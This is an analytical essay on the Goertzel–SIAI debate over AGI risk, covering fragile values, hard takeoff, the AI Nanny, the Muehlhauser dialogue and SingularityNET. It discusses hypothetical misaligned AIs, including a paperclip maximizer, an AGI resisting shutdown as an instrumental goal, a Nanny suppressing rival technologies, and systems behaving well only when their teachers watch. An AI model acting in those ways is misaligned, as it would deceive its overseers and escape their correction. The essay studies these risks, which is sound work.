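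Another weakness in the premise about random minds, which Goertzel doesn't press, is that nobody will build an AGI by picking a mind at random. Its builders will be aiming at something, and we can learn little from the proportion of unfriendly minds among all possible ones unless we know how well the builders aim. Yudkowsky was aware of this. In the comments on his essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he compared hoping for a good outcome to hoping to win a lottery, and gave the reasons as "big space, small target, poor aim". The argument about fragile values is supposed to settle the size of the target and the quality of the aim.

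### Are human values fragile?

Goertzel concludes that human values are "fairly robust". He argues that they have changed throughout history, already take many forms and will probably keep changing along with AGI and other technologies.

Yudkowsky used "fragility" differently, to mean that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one could make the whole future worthless. One of his examples was boredom, the desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. He thought most possible goal-seeking machines would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found. A machine that shared every human value except this one might fill the galaxy with copies of a single pleasant experience.

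A reader in the LessWrong thread made the same correction. This reader saw the main danger as the difficulty of putting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, rather than the chance that they will drift once there. Most programmers, the reader argued, underestimate this difficulty and settle for "hacky" solutions. If that is right, the variety of human values in history offers little reassurance. A Victorian bishop and a modern software engineer disagree about a great deal, but both get bored, and neither wants to see the planet turned into paperclips. That happens in a standard example from Yudkowsky's circle, where a superintelligence's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

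Goertzel also supplies evidence for the other side. Later in the essay, he calls human value nebulous, fuzzy and ever-shifting, and says that people grasp it mostly through practice and empathy and can't easily put it into words. He offers this as a reason why nobody could prove an AGI safe, but it is an equally good reason to expect that its builders will get its values wrong.

This objection defeats Goertzel's answer, but it doesn't establish that values are fragile. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had never shown the core of human morality to be complex. A very short formula produces the endlessly intricate Mandelbrot set, and ethics might be similar, though nobody has found a formula for it. Goertzel had a better reply in his own essay, where he writes that people could best pass on values to an AGI by living and working with it, without writing them down. In 2010 nobody had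 an AGI to test this on.

Another participant in the thread granted that our values had survived the change from Victorian times, but pointed out that this took generations, while an AGI might transform the world in weeks. Values could be as robust as a mountain is against the weather and still not survive "falling into the sun".

In *Value Deathism* (2010), Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, argued that even a slow change in values is harmful. He reasoned that future minds with different values from ours will not shape the future as we would want, whether the change takes a week or a thousand years. He compared people who accept this loss because it seems unavoidable to those who persuade themselves that death is good.

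One of Goertzel's commenters pointed out an ambiguity in the phrase "our values" that explains much of the disagreement. The phrase can mean the values of modern, educated Westerners, or a core that all civilizations have shared, such as the view that exterminating humanity to make paperclips would be bad. Goertzel and Hanson seemed to be talking about the modern values, and Yudkowsky about the shared core. Another commenter thought that some changes in values are improvements by our ancestors' own standards. Our ancestors condemned lending money at interest, but might have changed their minds if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy.

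Nesov is right that a slow loss is still a loss, but he doesn't distinguish between losing a value and learning something. Goertzel does in his cosmism, because he requires growth to keep some continuity with what came before. A universe of paperclips would fail that requirement as badly as it fails Yudkowsky's. Goertzel and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about how easily an AGI could produce a bad future than about which futures would be bad.

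### Takeoff and the other futurists

Goertzel thinks a hard takeoff is possible but does not know how to estimate the odds confidently. He considers it very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expects progress up to that level to be fairly gradual. This is reassuring about the years before a takeoff but does not count against the premise, which concerns what happens after an AGI has reached the critical level. A LessWrong reader compared the situation to nuclear fission, where scientists took years to understand the physics but the chain reaction is very fast.

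The danger from badly specified values depends partly on whether there is a hard takeoff. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay agreed that a machine relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would ruin the future, but added that it could do so only with an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Where many systems compete, none can impose its goal on the universe. Someone who doubts the hard takeoff therefore has some reason to worry less about fragile values too, although humans might still fare badly among the competing systems.

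On the last premise, Goertzel has no strong sense of how likely a good outcome is if the AGI that takes off seems friendly but nobody has proved that it is, so his answer supports neither side. He suspects that the likelihood depends on many features of the system, and that researchers will identify them by experimenting with early AGIs.

Goertzel adds that most other knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with SIAI's view did not accept the Scary Idea, and names Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. Hanson (2010), in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, partly confirmed this. He doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and doubted even more that its creators could constrain it with a provably friendly design. But he thought it likely that the world economy would suddenly grow much faster and that most future intelligence would be machine-based.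 He also considered it inevitable that uncontrolled competition would produce creatures whose values differed from ours and whose behavior we would dislike. In this sense he called a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely.

Hanson accepted that future because he thought that trying to set up a world government to prevent it would be riskier. His position therefore supports the case against SIAI's picture of a single runaway machine and its remedy, but it offers little support for the view that things will probably turn out well for people like us.

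Goertzel's use of Bostrom is more doubtful. A LessWrong reader asked for a reference, and another offered an earlier paper in which Bostrom warns against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human ones. The first reader replied that Goertzel urged caution too. They needed a passage showing whether Bostrom thought projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race, and nobody produced one.

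Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought him much closer to SIAI's position. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) describes him as arguing that AI poses a potentially major existential risk, and that governments should regulate its development heavily and perhaps allow only a small set of approved researchers to work on it. But a 2014 book can't show what Bostrom believed in 2010, and a potentially major risk isn't necessarily a highly likely one. Goertzel may have reported Bostrom's view correctly, but he gave no evidence, so citing Bostrom adds little to his case.

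### Possible and likely

Goertzel's central point is that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. To illustrate with invented numbers that neither side proposed, suppose that the Scary Idea needs all four premises, and that each has a probability of 0.9 if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If each probability is 0.5 instead, the chance is about 0.06.

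This supports Goertzel in one respect, because a person can find every step very plausible and still reach a conclusion that is only more likely than not. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, one would need to be nearly 99 percent sure of each premise. The commenters who treated Goertzel as a future mass murderer needed roughly that much confidence, and they had not shown how they got it.

But the calculation does not show that disaster is unlikely. For that, Goertzel would need evidence that at least one premise is probably false. If he could show that the chance of a hard takeoff was 1 percent, for example, the product could not exceed 1 percent. He offers no such evidence, and says he can't estimate the odds of a takeoff and has no strong sense of how one would end. Someone that uncertain about the premises should also be uncertain about the conclusion, and any answer between 6 and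 66 percent would be compatible with what he wrote.

The lower figure is not very reassuring, for two further reasons. First, the claims about random minds and fragile values mainly support the claim that an unproven design would end badly, so multiplying all four probabilities may count the same doubts more than once. If we treat only the takeoff and its bad ending as separate steps, the results rise to 0.81 and 0.25. Second, the product covers only one route to catastrophe. People might also not survive Hanson's future of competing machines, which needs no sudden takeoff by a single system.

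One participant in the LessWrong thread cited a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which respondents put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5 percent, and contrasted it with a much more pessimistic statement that Yudkowsky had made in 2005. Another replied that the two were estimates of different things. The poll's respondents were estimating the chance that someone would build AI and that it would turn out badly, while Yudkowsky was assuming that somebody had built it and that Goertzel's company, Novamente, had finished first. The two are easy to reconcile. If there were a 10 percent chance that anybody would build such a machine in that period, and a 50 percent chance that it would then be unfriendly, the overall risk would be the poll's 5 percent.

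### Does caution need a high probability?

Several LessWrong readers thought the argument about likelihood missed the point, because even a small chance of extinction is bad enough. One of them assigned a value of 1 to the benefit of continuing AI development, minus 1 million to the end of humanity, and zero to stopping development to work on safety. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the expected value of continuing is roughly minus 10,000. If there is only a 1 percent chance that this estimate is right, and no danger otherwise, the expected value is still about minus 99. On these figures, continuing is worse than stopping unless the risk is below about one in a million.

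Others replied that this was Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The usual objection to such arguments is that anyone can invent an unlikely but enormous disaster and demand that we put preventing it first. One reader mentioned murderous aliens and killer vacuum cleaners. But the comparison is unfair if the chance is about 1 percent, since events with that probability happen all the time and people insure themselves against rarer ones. Goertzel calls AGI a potential existential risk and can't estimate the odds of a takeoff, so he had no basis for calling the chance negligible.

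The real mistake in the example is to value stopping at zero, because if Goertzel stopped, other people would continue, and they might be less careful. Suppose the risk to the world is 1 percent while he works. If his stopping lowered it to 0.9 percent, it would be worth about 1,000 units, far more than the 1 unit he gives up. If his absence let a reckless group finish first and raised the risk to 1.1 percent, stopping would do about 1,000 units of harm. The size of the stakes makes it very important to know whether his stopping would raise or lower the risk, but we can't infer the answer from the stakes alone.

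So the readers were correct that precaution does not need a high probability, and Goertzel's distinction between possible and likely can't justify carrying on as before. Their argument is a good reason to do more safety research, which he also wanted, but it would justify abandoning OpenCog only if someone showed that doing so would make the world safer. Goertzel also thought that delay would harm the people an AGI might have cured.

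### Can anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel doubts that provably safe AGI, the proposed alternative to ordinary AGI research, is possible. He complains that people rarely explain what "provably" means. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions are true, so he suggests that a provably safe AGI might be one whose safety follows from mathematics together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He then asks whether that party would be most scientists or SIAI itself.

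Some of Goertzel's objections hold a proof of safety to too high a standard. He notes that a proof about a real computer depends on our current understanding of physics, so it might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That is true of every proof about a physical machine, and engineers still find such proofs useful. He also imagines aliens waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down to eat us or merge with us. No proof could rule this out, but people who ask for a safe AGI are not asking for protection from aliens.

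Goertzel's point about goals is much better. Even if researchers proved that a certain kind of AGI would always pursue a goal G, they would still have to express "safety" or "friendliness" as a mathematically precise G, and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and would act where those wishes agreed. Goertzel called this a great science-fiction notion but "incredibly infeasible". He preferred his own idea, Coherent Aggregated Volition, and admitted that it came with no guarantee either.

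He also suspects that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He bases this on neuroscience and his own design work. GOLEM, the one design of his that he thought might allow a proof, would need far too much computing power to be built. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still thought a guarantee was unlikely to be possible.

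One LessWrong reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood SIAI as asking for a guarantee of this sort. According to the reader, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could prove to itself, before changing its own code, that the change would preserve its values. Its designers would need to understand those values deeply, but would not have to prove that the machine was harmless. The reader compared what Yudkowsky asked of AGI researchers to learning how a whole unfamiliar program works before fixing a bug in it, rather than just patching the line that seems to cause the bug.

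If that is what he meant, Goertzel's definition attributes too strong a demand to SIAI. But the people who had attacked Goertzel on his blog did ask for a proof, and one wanted 100 percent certainty. There are also many positions between hoping for the best and waiting for a proof. Another reader, for example, thought a complete proof was infeasible because it would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself, but still wanted researchers to move in that direction.

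Some readers concluded that if Goertzel is right and a proof is impossible, nobody should build AGI. Others answered that a plan with some chance of success is better than one with practically none. The first group replied that without a proof the chance of a good outcome is also practically zero, but this assumes the Scary Idea. If proof is impossible, that doesn't help either side decide how dangerous AGI is, but it does make SIAI's proposed remedy less useful, which is very bad if the danger is real.

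### Build, study, decide

Goertzel calls the ethics of AGI a "Very Important Problem". He proposes that researchers first build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers. They would study how these systems think and how they behave ethically, and work towards a theory that covers both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause development because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

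Believers in the Scary Idea object that one of the toddler-level AGIs might rapidly improve itself. Several programmers in the LessWrong thread compared this to their own work. New software nearly always has bugs, and programmers find them by running it. With a self-improving AGI, the bugs might be in the part that keeps it from killing us, and programmers might not survive the first test run to fix them. Other readers thought it absurd that people could build an intelligent machine but not a safe way to test it. One proposed an "open loop", in which an AGI would design improvements to itself but would not be allowed to carry them out. Its makers might ask a few such machines, only somewhat cleverer than people, to design a provably friendly successor.

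If Goertzel is right that no takeoff can happen much below the human level, then artificial toddlers and video-game characters are safe to study, and people would learn more from them than from theory alone. This is the best part of his case. It is less clear how widely the lessons would apply, because a theory based on artificial toddlers would also need to hold for the minds whose behavior his manifesto had called unpredictable.

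Goertzel worried more about people than about takeoffs. He feared that "nasty people" would use early AGIs for destruction, or would hurriedly build a superhuman AGI that then did bad things of its own volition. When a LessWrong reader asked how this differed from the Scary Idea, another drew an analogy to nuclear weapons. If the danger is that someone may drop the bomb, we can try to control who has it, but if the first nuclear reaction might set fire to the atmosphere, nobody should start one. The analogy separates the misuse of an obedient machine from the Scary Idea, but it doesn't separate the AGI built in a hurry, which is dangerous whoever owns it. Goertzel had therefore accepted part of the Scary Idea, though he attributed that danger to worse engineers.

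The last step of his plan is the least developed. He doesn't say who would make the decision for humanity, or how they would enforce it on a group that disagreed. He lists a pause among the options, but a few paragraphs later he writes that the human race is not going to halt technological progress voluntarily: "It's just not happening." If he was right, researchers who found early AGIs to be dangerous would have no way to stop more from being built.

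## 2011–2016: replies from AI-risk researchers and Goertzel's alternatives

By September 2011, Goertzel thought that if people could not stop one another from building dangerous AGIs, a machine might have to. Goertzel (2011) developed this idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, a year after listing a "Nanny" as one of humanity's options. The Nanny would police the world for up to 200 years while people learned how to launch the singularity safely. Over the next five years, he added gentler proposals. AI-risk researchers answered some of them, most fully in a public dialogue between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's new executive director.

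### The AI Nanny

Goertzel's argument has five premises. The first is that nobody can in practice halt technological progress. The second and third are that, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and fewer resources, and people become less able to spot and prevent the danger. The fourth is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could reliably bring about a good singularity. The fifth is that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel called the fifth premise a value judgment and the others likely but uncertain. To illustrate the danger, he imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists.

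The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and in the streets, and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve its goals, which would include:

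- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
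- a duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals

Some of these conflict. Somebody would have to design and test a more intelligent AI before the Nanny could hand over control, but that is the technology the Nanny would have most reason to suppress. To work out what people would oppose if they knew about it, the Nanny would also need a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Goertzel had called infeasible.

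Muehlhauser and his SIAI colleague Anna Salamon disputed the premise that a Nanny would be easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry, they suggested that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel replied that a Nanny would not need to rewrite itself radically, so its designers could avoid the very hard problem of keeping an AI's goals intact through such rewrites. Muehlhauser doubted this, because he expected any advanced AI to want to improve itself to achieve its goals better.

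Even if Goertzel is right about self-modification, the designers still have to give the Nanny the right goals to begin with. He admitted that this was a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard was the Nanny's duty to listen to suggestions, but he conceded that it might misinterpret that duty too. A later paper, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, makes the related criticism that his Nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control. That seems right if humans are to the Nanny as apes are to humans, since apes have very little control over us.

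Goertzel knew that the Nanny also conflicts with his opposition to central control. He wrote that he hated bosses and bureaucracies and that the idea of a Nanny irritated him. He defended it as he would defend government, as something offensive that human nature makes necessary. But people can vote out or overthrow a government. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he raised the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw in the Nanny soon after switching it on, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

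Goertzel thought a Nanny could be installed either by a group acting without anyone else's consent or by the most powerful governments, if they cooperated more closely than they do today. He preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly because its builders would find it harder to include a secret command that made the Nanny obey only them. He thought governments would cooperate more easily once their leaders understood the risks. Yet five months later, Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments were very unlikely to agree on an effective AGI ban, because some countries would press ahead for the economic benefits. Governments that can't agree on a ban seem even less likely to agree to put a machine in charge of them all. The other route requires a small group to decide for everyone, and Goertzel and Pitt were deeply skeptical of "self-appointed elite groups". They asked how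 a Nanny could come to power ethically but did not answer the question.

The time limit is therefore the only real concession to Goertzel's dislike of central control, and people would have to trust the Nanny to keep to it. In a 2012 paper for philosophers, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would prevent the singularity forever, as one way humanity might choose never to build superintelligence. In the 2011 essay, he said he was not calling on anyone to start building a Nanny, only to think seriously about it and about alternatives.

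### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel's paper with Joel Pitt, a colleague on OpenCog, fits his politics much better. Goertzel and Pitt looked for ways to make an AGI "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly, without guaranteeing it or relying on a world policeman.

Several of their nine methods concern design and upbringing. Human ethics draws on several kinds of memory, so they wanted an AGI to have all of them. It would remember similar cases, mirror other people's feelings, reason from principles, and acquire good habits. Teachers would match lessons to its stage of development, since it would understand little about justice before it had learned to share. In the OpenCog project, they planned to let human players teach game characters in a shared virtual world.

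They did not want to copy human motivation, however, because people often abuse power and because human empathy depends partly on having a body and having been a baby, which a robot or a chat program lacks. They recommended giving the AGI a few stable "top goals" from which it would derive the rest, though these goals might not govern everything it did.

Goertzel and Pitt also proposed keeping the AGI in close contact with people. It should improve itself slowly at first and consult humans as it does so, almost the opposite of the common proposal to lock an AGI in a sealed "box". They thought the internet could help it learn what people value, but that short posts and quarrels among strangers would teach it little. They wanted online versions of the long, structured conversations that had helped opponents in South Africa find a peaceful way out of apartheid. They also suggested building a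 community of AGIs that would correct any member that began to behave badly.

They admitted that such a community could not protect anyone from a member that underwent a hard takeoff. This is a serious gap, because SIAI worried most about a hard takeoff. The reader who posted the paper for discussion on LessWrong doubted that its methods would work after a hard takeoff, but found its criticism of regulation fairly convincing.

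Goertzel and Pitt had argued that governments could not tell AGI research from ordinary AI research, and would not give up the benefits of either, before an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes everybody think human-level AGI is close. After that moment, they expected countries to race one another. They also argued that a ban that some countries broke could be worse than no ban, because the work would move to countries that cared less about safety.

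They also defended openness, arguing that more people can find the flaws in a public design and that a secret project can still fall into the wrong hands. They granted that terrorists might copy an open-source AGI, but observed that terrorist groups had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because their members were rarely good engineers. Goertzel had seemed much more worried about terrorists when he argued for an AI Nanny.

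The last of the nine methods is to develop AGI sooner. Goertzel and Pitt argue that because computers and programming tools keep improving, the same ideas would take longer to turn into working systems in 2012 than in 2022, giving researchers more time to develop the ethics alongside the software. One LessWrong reader called this "a little shaky" and pointed out that Goertzel would benefit if people followed the advice. That is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it. A better objection is that early work also brings the dangerous stage closer. The method gains time only if it lengthens that stage by more than it brings its start forward, and Goertzel and Pitt didn't try to estimate either amount.

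At least one scholar took up their general approach. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, agreed that people might improve the odds but argued that mainstream ethical theories were the wrong ones to teach an AGI because they treat ethics as a monologue.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) on 13 January by listing six points on which he thought they agreed: (1) involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it; (2) people can improve themselves by merging with technology; (3) humanity is on a risky course and is unlikely to halt progress voluntarily; (4) AGI will probably arrive this century; (5) AGI will transform the world completely, and could be either an existential catastrophe or the best thing that ever happens to us; and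 (6) a good outcome will require careful effort. Goertzel did not dispute any of this, although he was building an AGI and Muehlhauser ran an institute that warned against doing so without a theory of Friendliness.

Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed about how to reason. He favored "Technical Rationality", which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with what psychologists know about human error. Goertzel used probability in his own AI designs but doubted that it should be so central. The standard mathematical arguments for that role assume, for example, that a mind reaches the same estimate however it reasons, which in practice would take unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser replied that an ideal can still guide minds that only approximate it. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason with very limited resources.

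Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon had told his students in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, a claim he called the Scary Idea. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He objected that nobody planned to build a random mind, and she fell back on "better safe than sorry". This is his paraphrase, but he reported similar conversations with Yudkowsky and several others at the Singularity Institute (SIAI). He asked the institute to reject the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

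Muehlhauser said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at SIAI and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. This was the largest concession either man made. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response" and said he would give up his own work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

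Some readers were puzzled that the danger did not alarm Goertzel more. Muehlhauser had written a paper with Salamon claiming that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. When he asked Goertzel for his opinion of it, Goertzel called the claim "almost obvious". One LessWrong reader asked whether Goertzel was nearly certain that his own design would produce the good kind of explosion, accepted a serious risk without seeing why it should worry anyone, or thought others would build AGI anyway and do it worse.

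Goertzel's defense is that "could" commits him only to a possibility. But his other writings suggest that the reader's last guess was largely right, since he thought nobody could stop AGI and careful builders should therefore hurry. His target with Pitt, making a Friendly AGI "significantly more likely than not", was also modest. If that meant a 70 percent chance, the chance of an unfriendly AGI would still be 30 percent. An unfriendly AGI would not necessarily kill everyone, but at those odds we would expect more alarm than he showed.

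Another reader thought that the argument for the Scary Idea was simple, but mostly restated the premises that Goertzel had already rejected.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed at greatest length about goals. Goertzel thought it would be "stupid" for a superintelligence to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He considered it very unlikely that a superintelligence would keep such a goal if experience could change its goals. Muehlhauser answered that a machine would judge any change by the goals it already had, so it would have no reason to give them up. Goertzel doubted that a real mind could run entirely on explicit goals, and he expected a real mind to drift away from silly ones. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

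This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's defense of the Nanny. When people asked why the Nanny would not replace its goals with selfish ones, he told them not to think of it as human. If an AI's design inclined it towards certain goals, he wrote, there was "no reason" why it would automatically be inclined to modify them. Muehlhauser could have said the same about the machine that liked Mickey Mouse. Goertzel might reply that the Nanny's goals are sensible and that its design restricts self-modification, but he would then need a way to tell which goals a superintelligence would find sensible.

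In April, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) turned to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, they disagreed about whether the thesis mattered. Goertzel granted that it might be true in principle, but proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that in practice minds at different levels of intelligence will tend to have different final goals.

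Bostrom had also argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel thought this followed only if something like natural selection produced the agents. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system makes plans, and a planner will pursue whatever helps its plans succeed.

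Muehlhauser was right about this, because even a machine that didn't evolve can work out that it can't finish a job after someone has switched it off. Goertzel had written a goal of this kind into the Nanny, which would have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its work. But Goertzel correctly pointed out that "a wide range" of goals is not nearly all goals, so it remains an open question whether the AGIs that people actually build will behave this way.

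Muehlhauser stopped in May because he thought they were no longer making much progress. In his closing statement, Goertzel said that both sides' intuitions were far stronger than their arguments. He felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could defend only the claim that this was plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is often true of modern societies, but it doesn't settle who ought to bear the burden of proof. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before they can sell it.

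### Two theses about values

In 2015, an article by Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, prompted Goertzel to try to state his intuition about raising an AGI more exactly. In a post that IEET published, Goertzel wrote that he did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning but thought he understood the intuition behind it. He looked for a similar claim that he could defend more easily and arrived at two, which he presented in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016).

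According to the Value Learning Thesis, if people teach an AGI human values through interaction and experience as its intelligence rises toward the human level, it will probably adopt those values genuinely. The Value Evolution Thesis is about an AGI that starts with human-like values and then repeatedly rewrites itself. Goertzel expected it to arrive at much the same states as a community of humans would if they gradually made themselves more intelligent, for example by altering their brains.

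Researchers could test the Value Learning Thesis by raising many AGIs in this way and seeing how they behave in unfamiliar situations, especially when they have power or believe that nobody is watching. If well-taught systems often behaved well only in front of their teachers, that would count heavily against the thesis. The word "genuinely" makes the thesis hard to test, because an AGI that had only learned to please its teachers would look the same during its lessons.

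The Value Evolution Thesis is much harder to test, because the humans in the comparison don't exist yet. It would still be evidence against the thesis if several AGIs began with the same human-like values and ended up with very different ones, since they could not all match the improved humans. Different human populations might also diverge, in which case Goertzel would need to specify which of them the AGI will resemble.

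Goertzel concluded that raising young AGIs with human-like values would probably lead to a future that is "generally desirable in a human sense". This also assumes that self-improving humans would end up with good values. They might gradually stop caring about people who had not improved themselves. An AGI could then fulfil the Value Evolution Thesis perfectly and still leave ordinary humans unprotected.

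Goertzel conceded that the theses were far from proven, and he had no machine to test them on. In January 2012 he had estimated that his team had implemented perhaps half of the OpenCog design. When he applied the theses to OpenCog in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), the design was still only partly implemented, and he wrote that nobody could be certain how well a complete version would work.

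### The reply to Bostrom

Goertzel aimed the theses at Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* came closest to the systematic case Goertzel had been demanding since 2010. Muehlhauser had said in their dialogue that the forthcoming book should be good. Goertzel's long review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, appeared in 2015. He granted that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments had some logical basis, but complained that people often discussed the worst cases as if someone had shown they were likely. He also thought the two men had wrongly attributed to AI in general the dangers of one kind of machine, which single-mindedly maximizes a reward.

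A year later, he argued that his two theses were more solid than Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and more relevant to the AGIs that people would build. He had a point about relevance, because the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and engineers will build only a few of those. But the orthogonality thesis and the Value Learning Thesis can both be true, since good teaching could reliably produce a superintelligence with good goals even if a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal. Goertzel therefore needed evidence that the teaching would work, and he could not get it without an AGI to teach. Bostrom does not seem to have published a reply.

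## 2017–2026: SingularityNET and the case for decentralized AGI

In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET to provide a network on which AGI could one day run without a central owner. The idea went back to the 1990s, when, he told Shapira, the early web convinced him that AI should run on many machines around the world, coordinating as the parts of the internet do. The network also offered a possible way out of the dilemma that had led him to the AI Nanny, which would have kept dangerous AGIs in check, but only through the kind of central control he hated. If many people shared control of AGI, a Nanny might not be needed.

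### A market for AI services

For now, SingularityNET is a marketplace where developers sell the use of their AI programs. Customers pay in a token called AGI, later renamed AGIX, which SingularityNET sold in 2017 on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can alter it. SingularityNET kept some of the tokens to pay people who write code for the platform.

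*AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, by the finance researcher Rischan Mafrur, describes how a sale works (Mafrur, 2025). A developer lists a service in a registry on the blockchain. A customer finds it there and places tokens in escrow, and the developer collects them once the job is done. Because blockchains are slow, the two sides can bundle many small payments and record only the total. Programs can also be customers. A program that summarizes news, for example, could pay another to translate foreign articles first. Goertzel recalls that in 2017 people thought an economy of AI agents paying one another was fanciful, and he says everyone now expects it.

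The blockchain handles the directory, the payments and the sellers' reputations, but the AI programs run on ordinary servers. Mafrur points out that customers have to trust a seller to run the program it advertised, because the surest way to check a result is often to repeat the computation. Mafrur also found that usage was modest and that many of the services differed little from what conventional websites offered.

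### The merger and who controls it

In March 2024 SingularityNET announced that it would merge its token with those of Fetch.ai, a platform for software agents, and Ocean Protocol, a data exchange. They called their joint venture the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. Goertzel joked to Shapira that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI".

According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, the alliance used Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, and later rebranded it as ASI. Holders of the other two tokens could exchange them at fixed rates. FXStreet (2024) reported that Fetch.ai's foundation created 1.48 billion new tokens for these exchanges, raising the supply to 2.63 billion. The three organizations kept their own staff, money and leaders.

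The law firm Mayer Brown examined the plan in *Three-Body Problem* (2024). A council of four founders would run the alliance, with Fetch.ai's Humayun Sheikh as chairman and Goertzel as chief executive. To admit a new project, issue more tokens or change the council's constitution, the alliance would need two-thirds of the council and a majority vote of token holders, and the three foundations would then have to ratify the decision. The council and the foundations could settle many other matters without asking the holders, and had no fiduciary duty to act in the holders' interest. SingularityNET needed a supermajority of its token holders to approve the merger, while Ocean Protocol joined without a holder vote. In October 2025 Ocean withdrew its directors and left the alliance, saying that it needed control of its own token's economics, according to The Block.

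Token votes also give more power to people with more tokens. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, counts 169,386 holders of the token but rates its concentration as "High" and gives a "major holding ratio" of 61.62 percent. Some of the largest accounts may belong to exchanges that hold tokens for thousands of customers, so this doesn't prove that a few people control the votes. But in Goertzel's argument, "thousands or millions of diverse stakeholders" would govern AGI, and a council of founders and a concentrated token fall far short of that.

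### Hyperon

Goertzel hopes to run an AGI called Hyperon on this network. Hyperon is open-source software that continues the work of OpenCog. It combines several kinds of AI around a shared memory called the Atomspace, which stores facts, rules and programs as a network. Links in the Atomspace can connect other links as well as individual items, so it can represent a statement about a statement. Each kind of AI can read what the others have stored there and add to it.

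Suppose a doctor asked such a system about a patient. A neural network might record in the Atomspace that a scan probably shows a tumor. A reasoning engine called Probabilistic Logic Networks could combine this uncertain fact with medical rules, and an evolutionary program could vary known treatments and keep the promising ones. Economic Attention Networks would divide computing time among these tasks. Goertzel's team created a programming language, MeTTa, to let the methods work together and make it easy for a program to rewrite itself.

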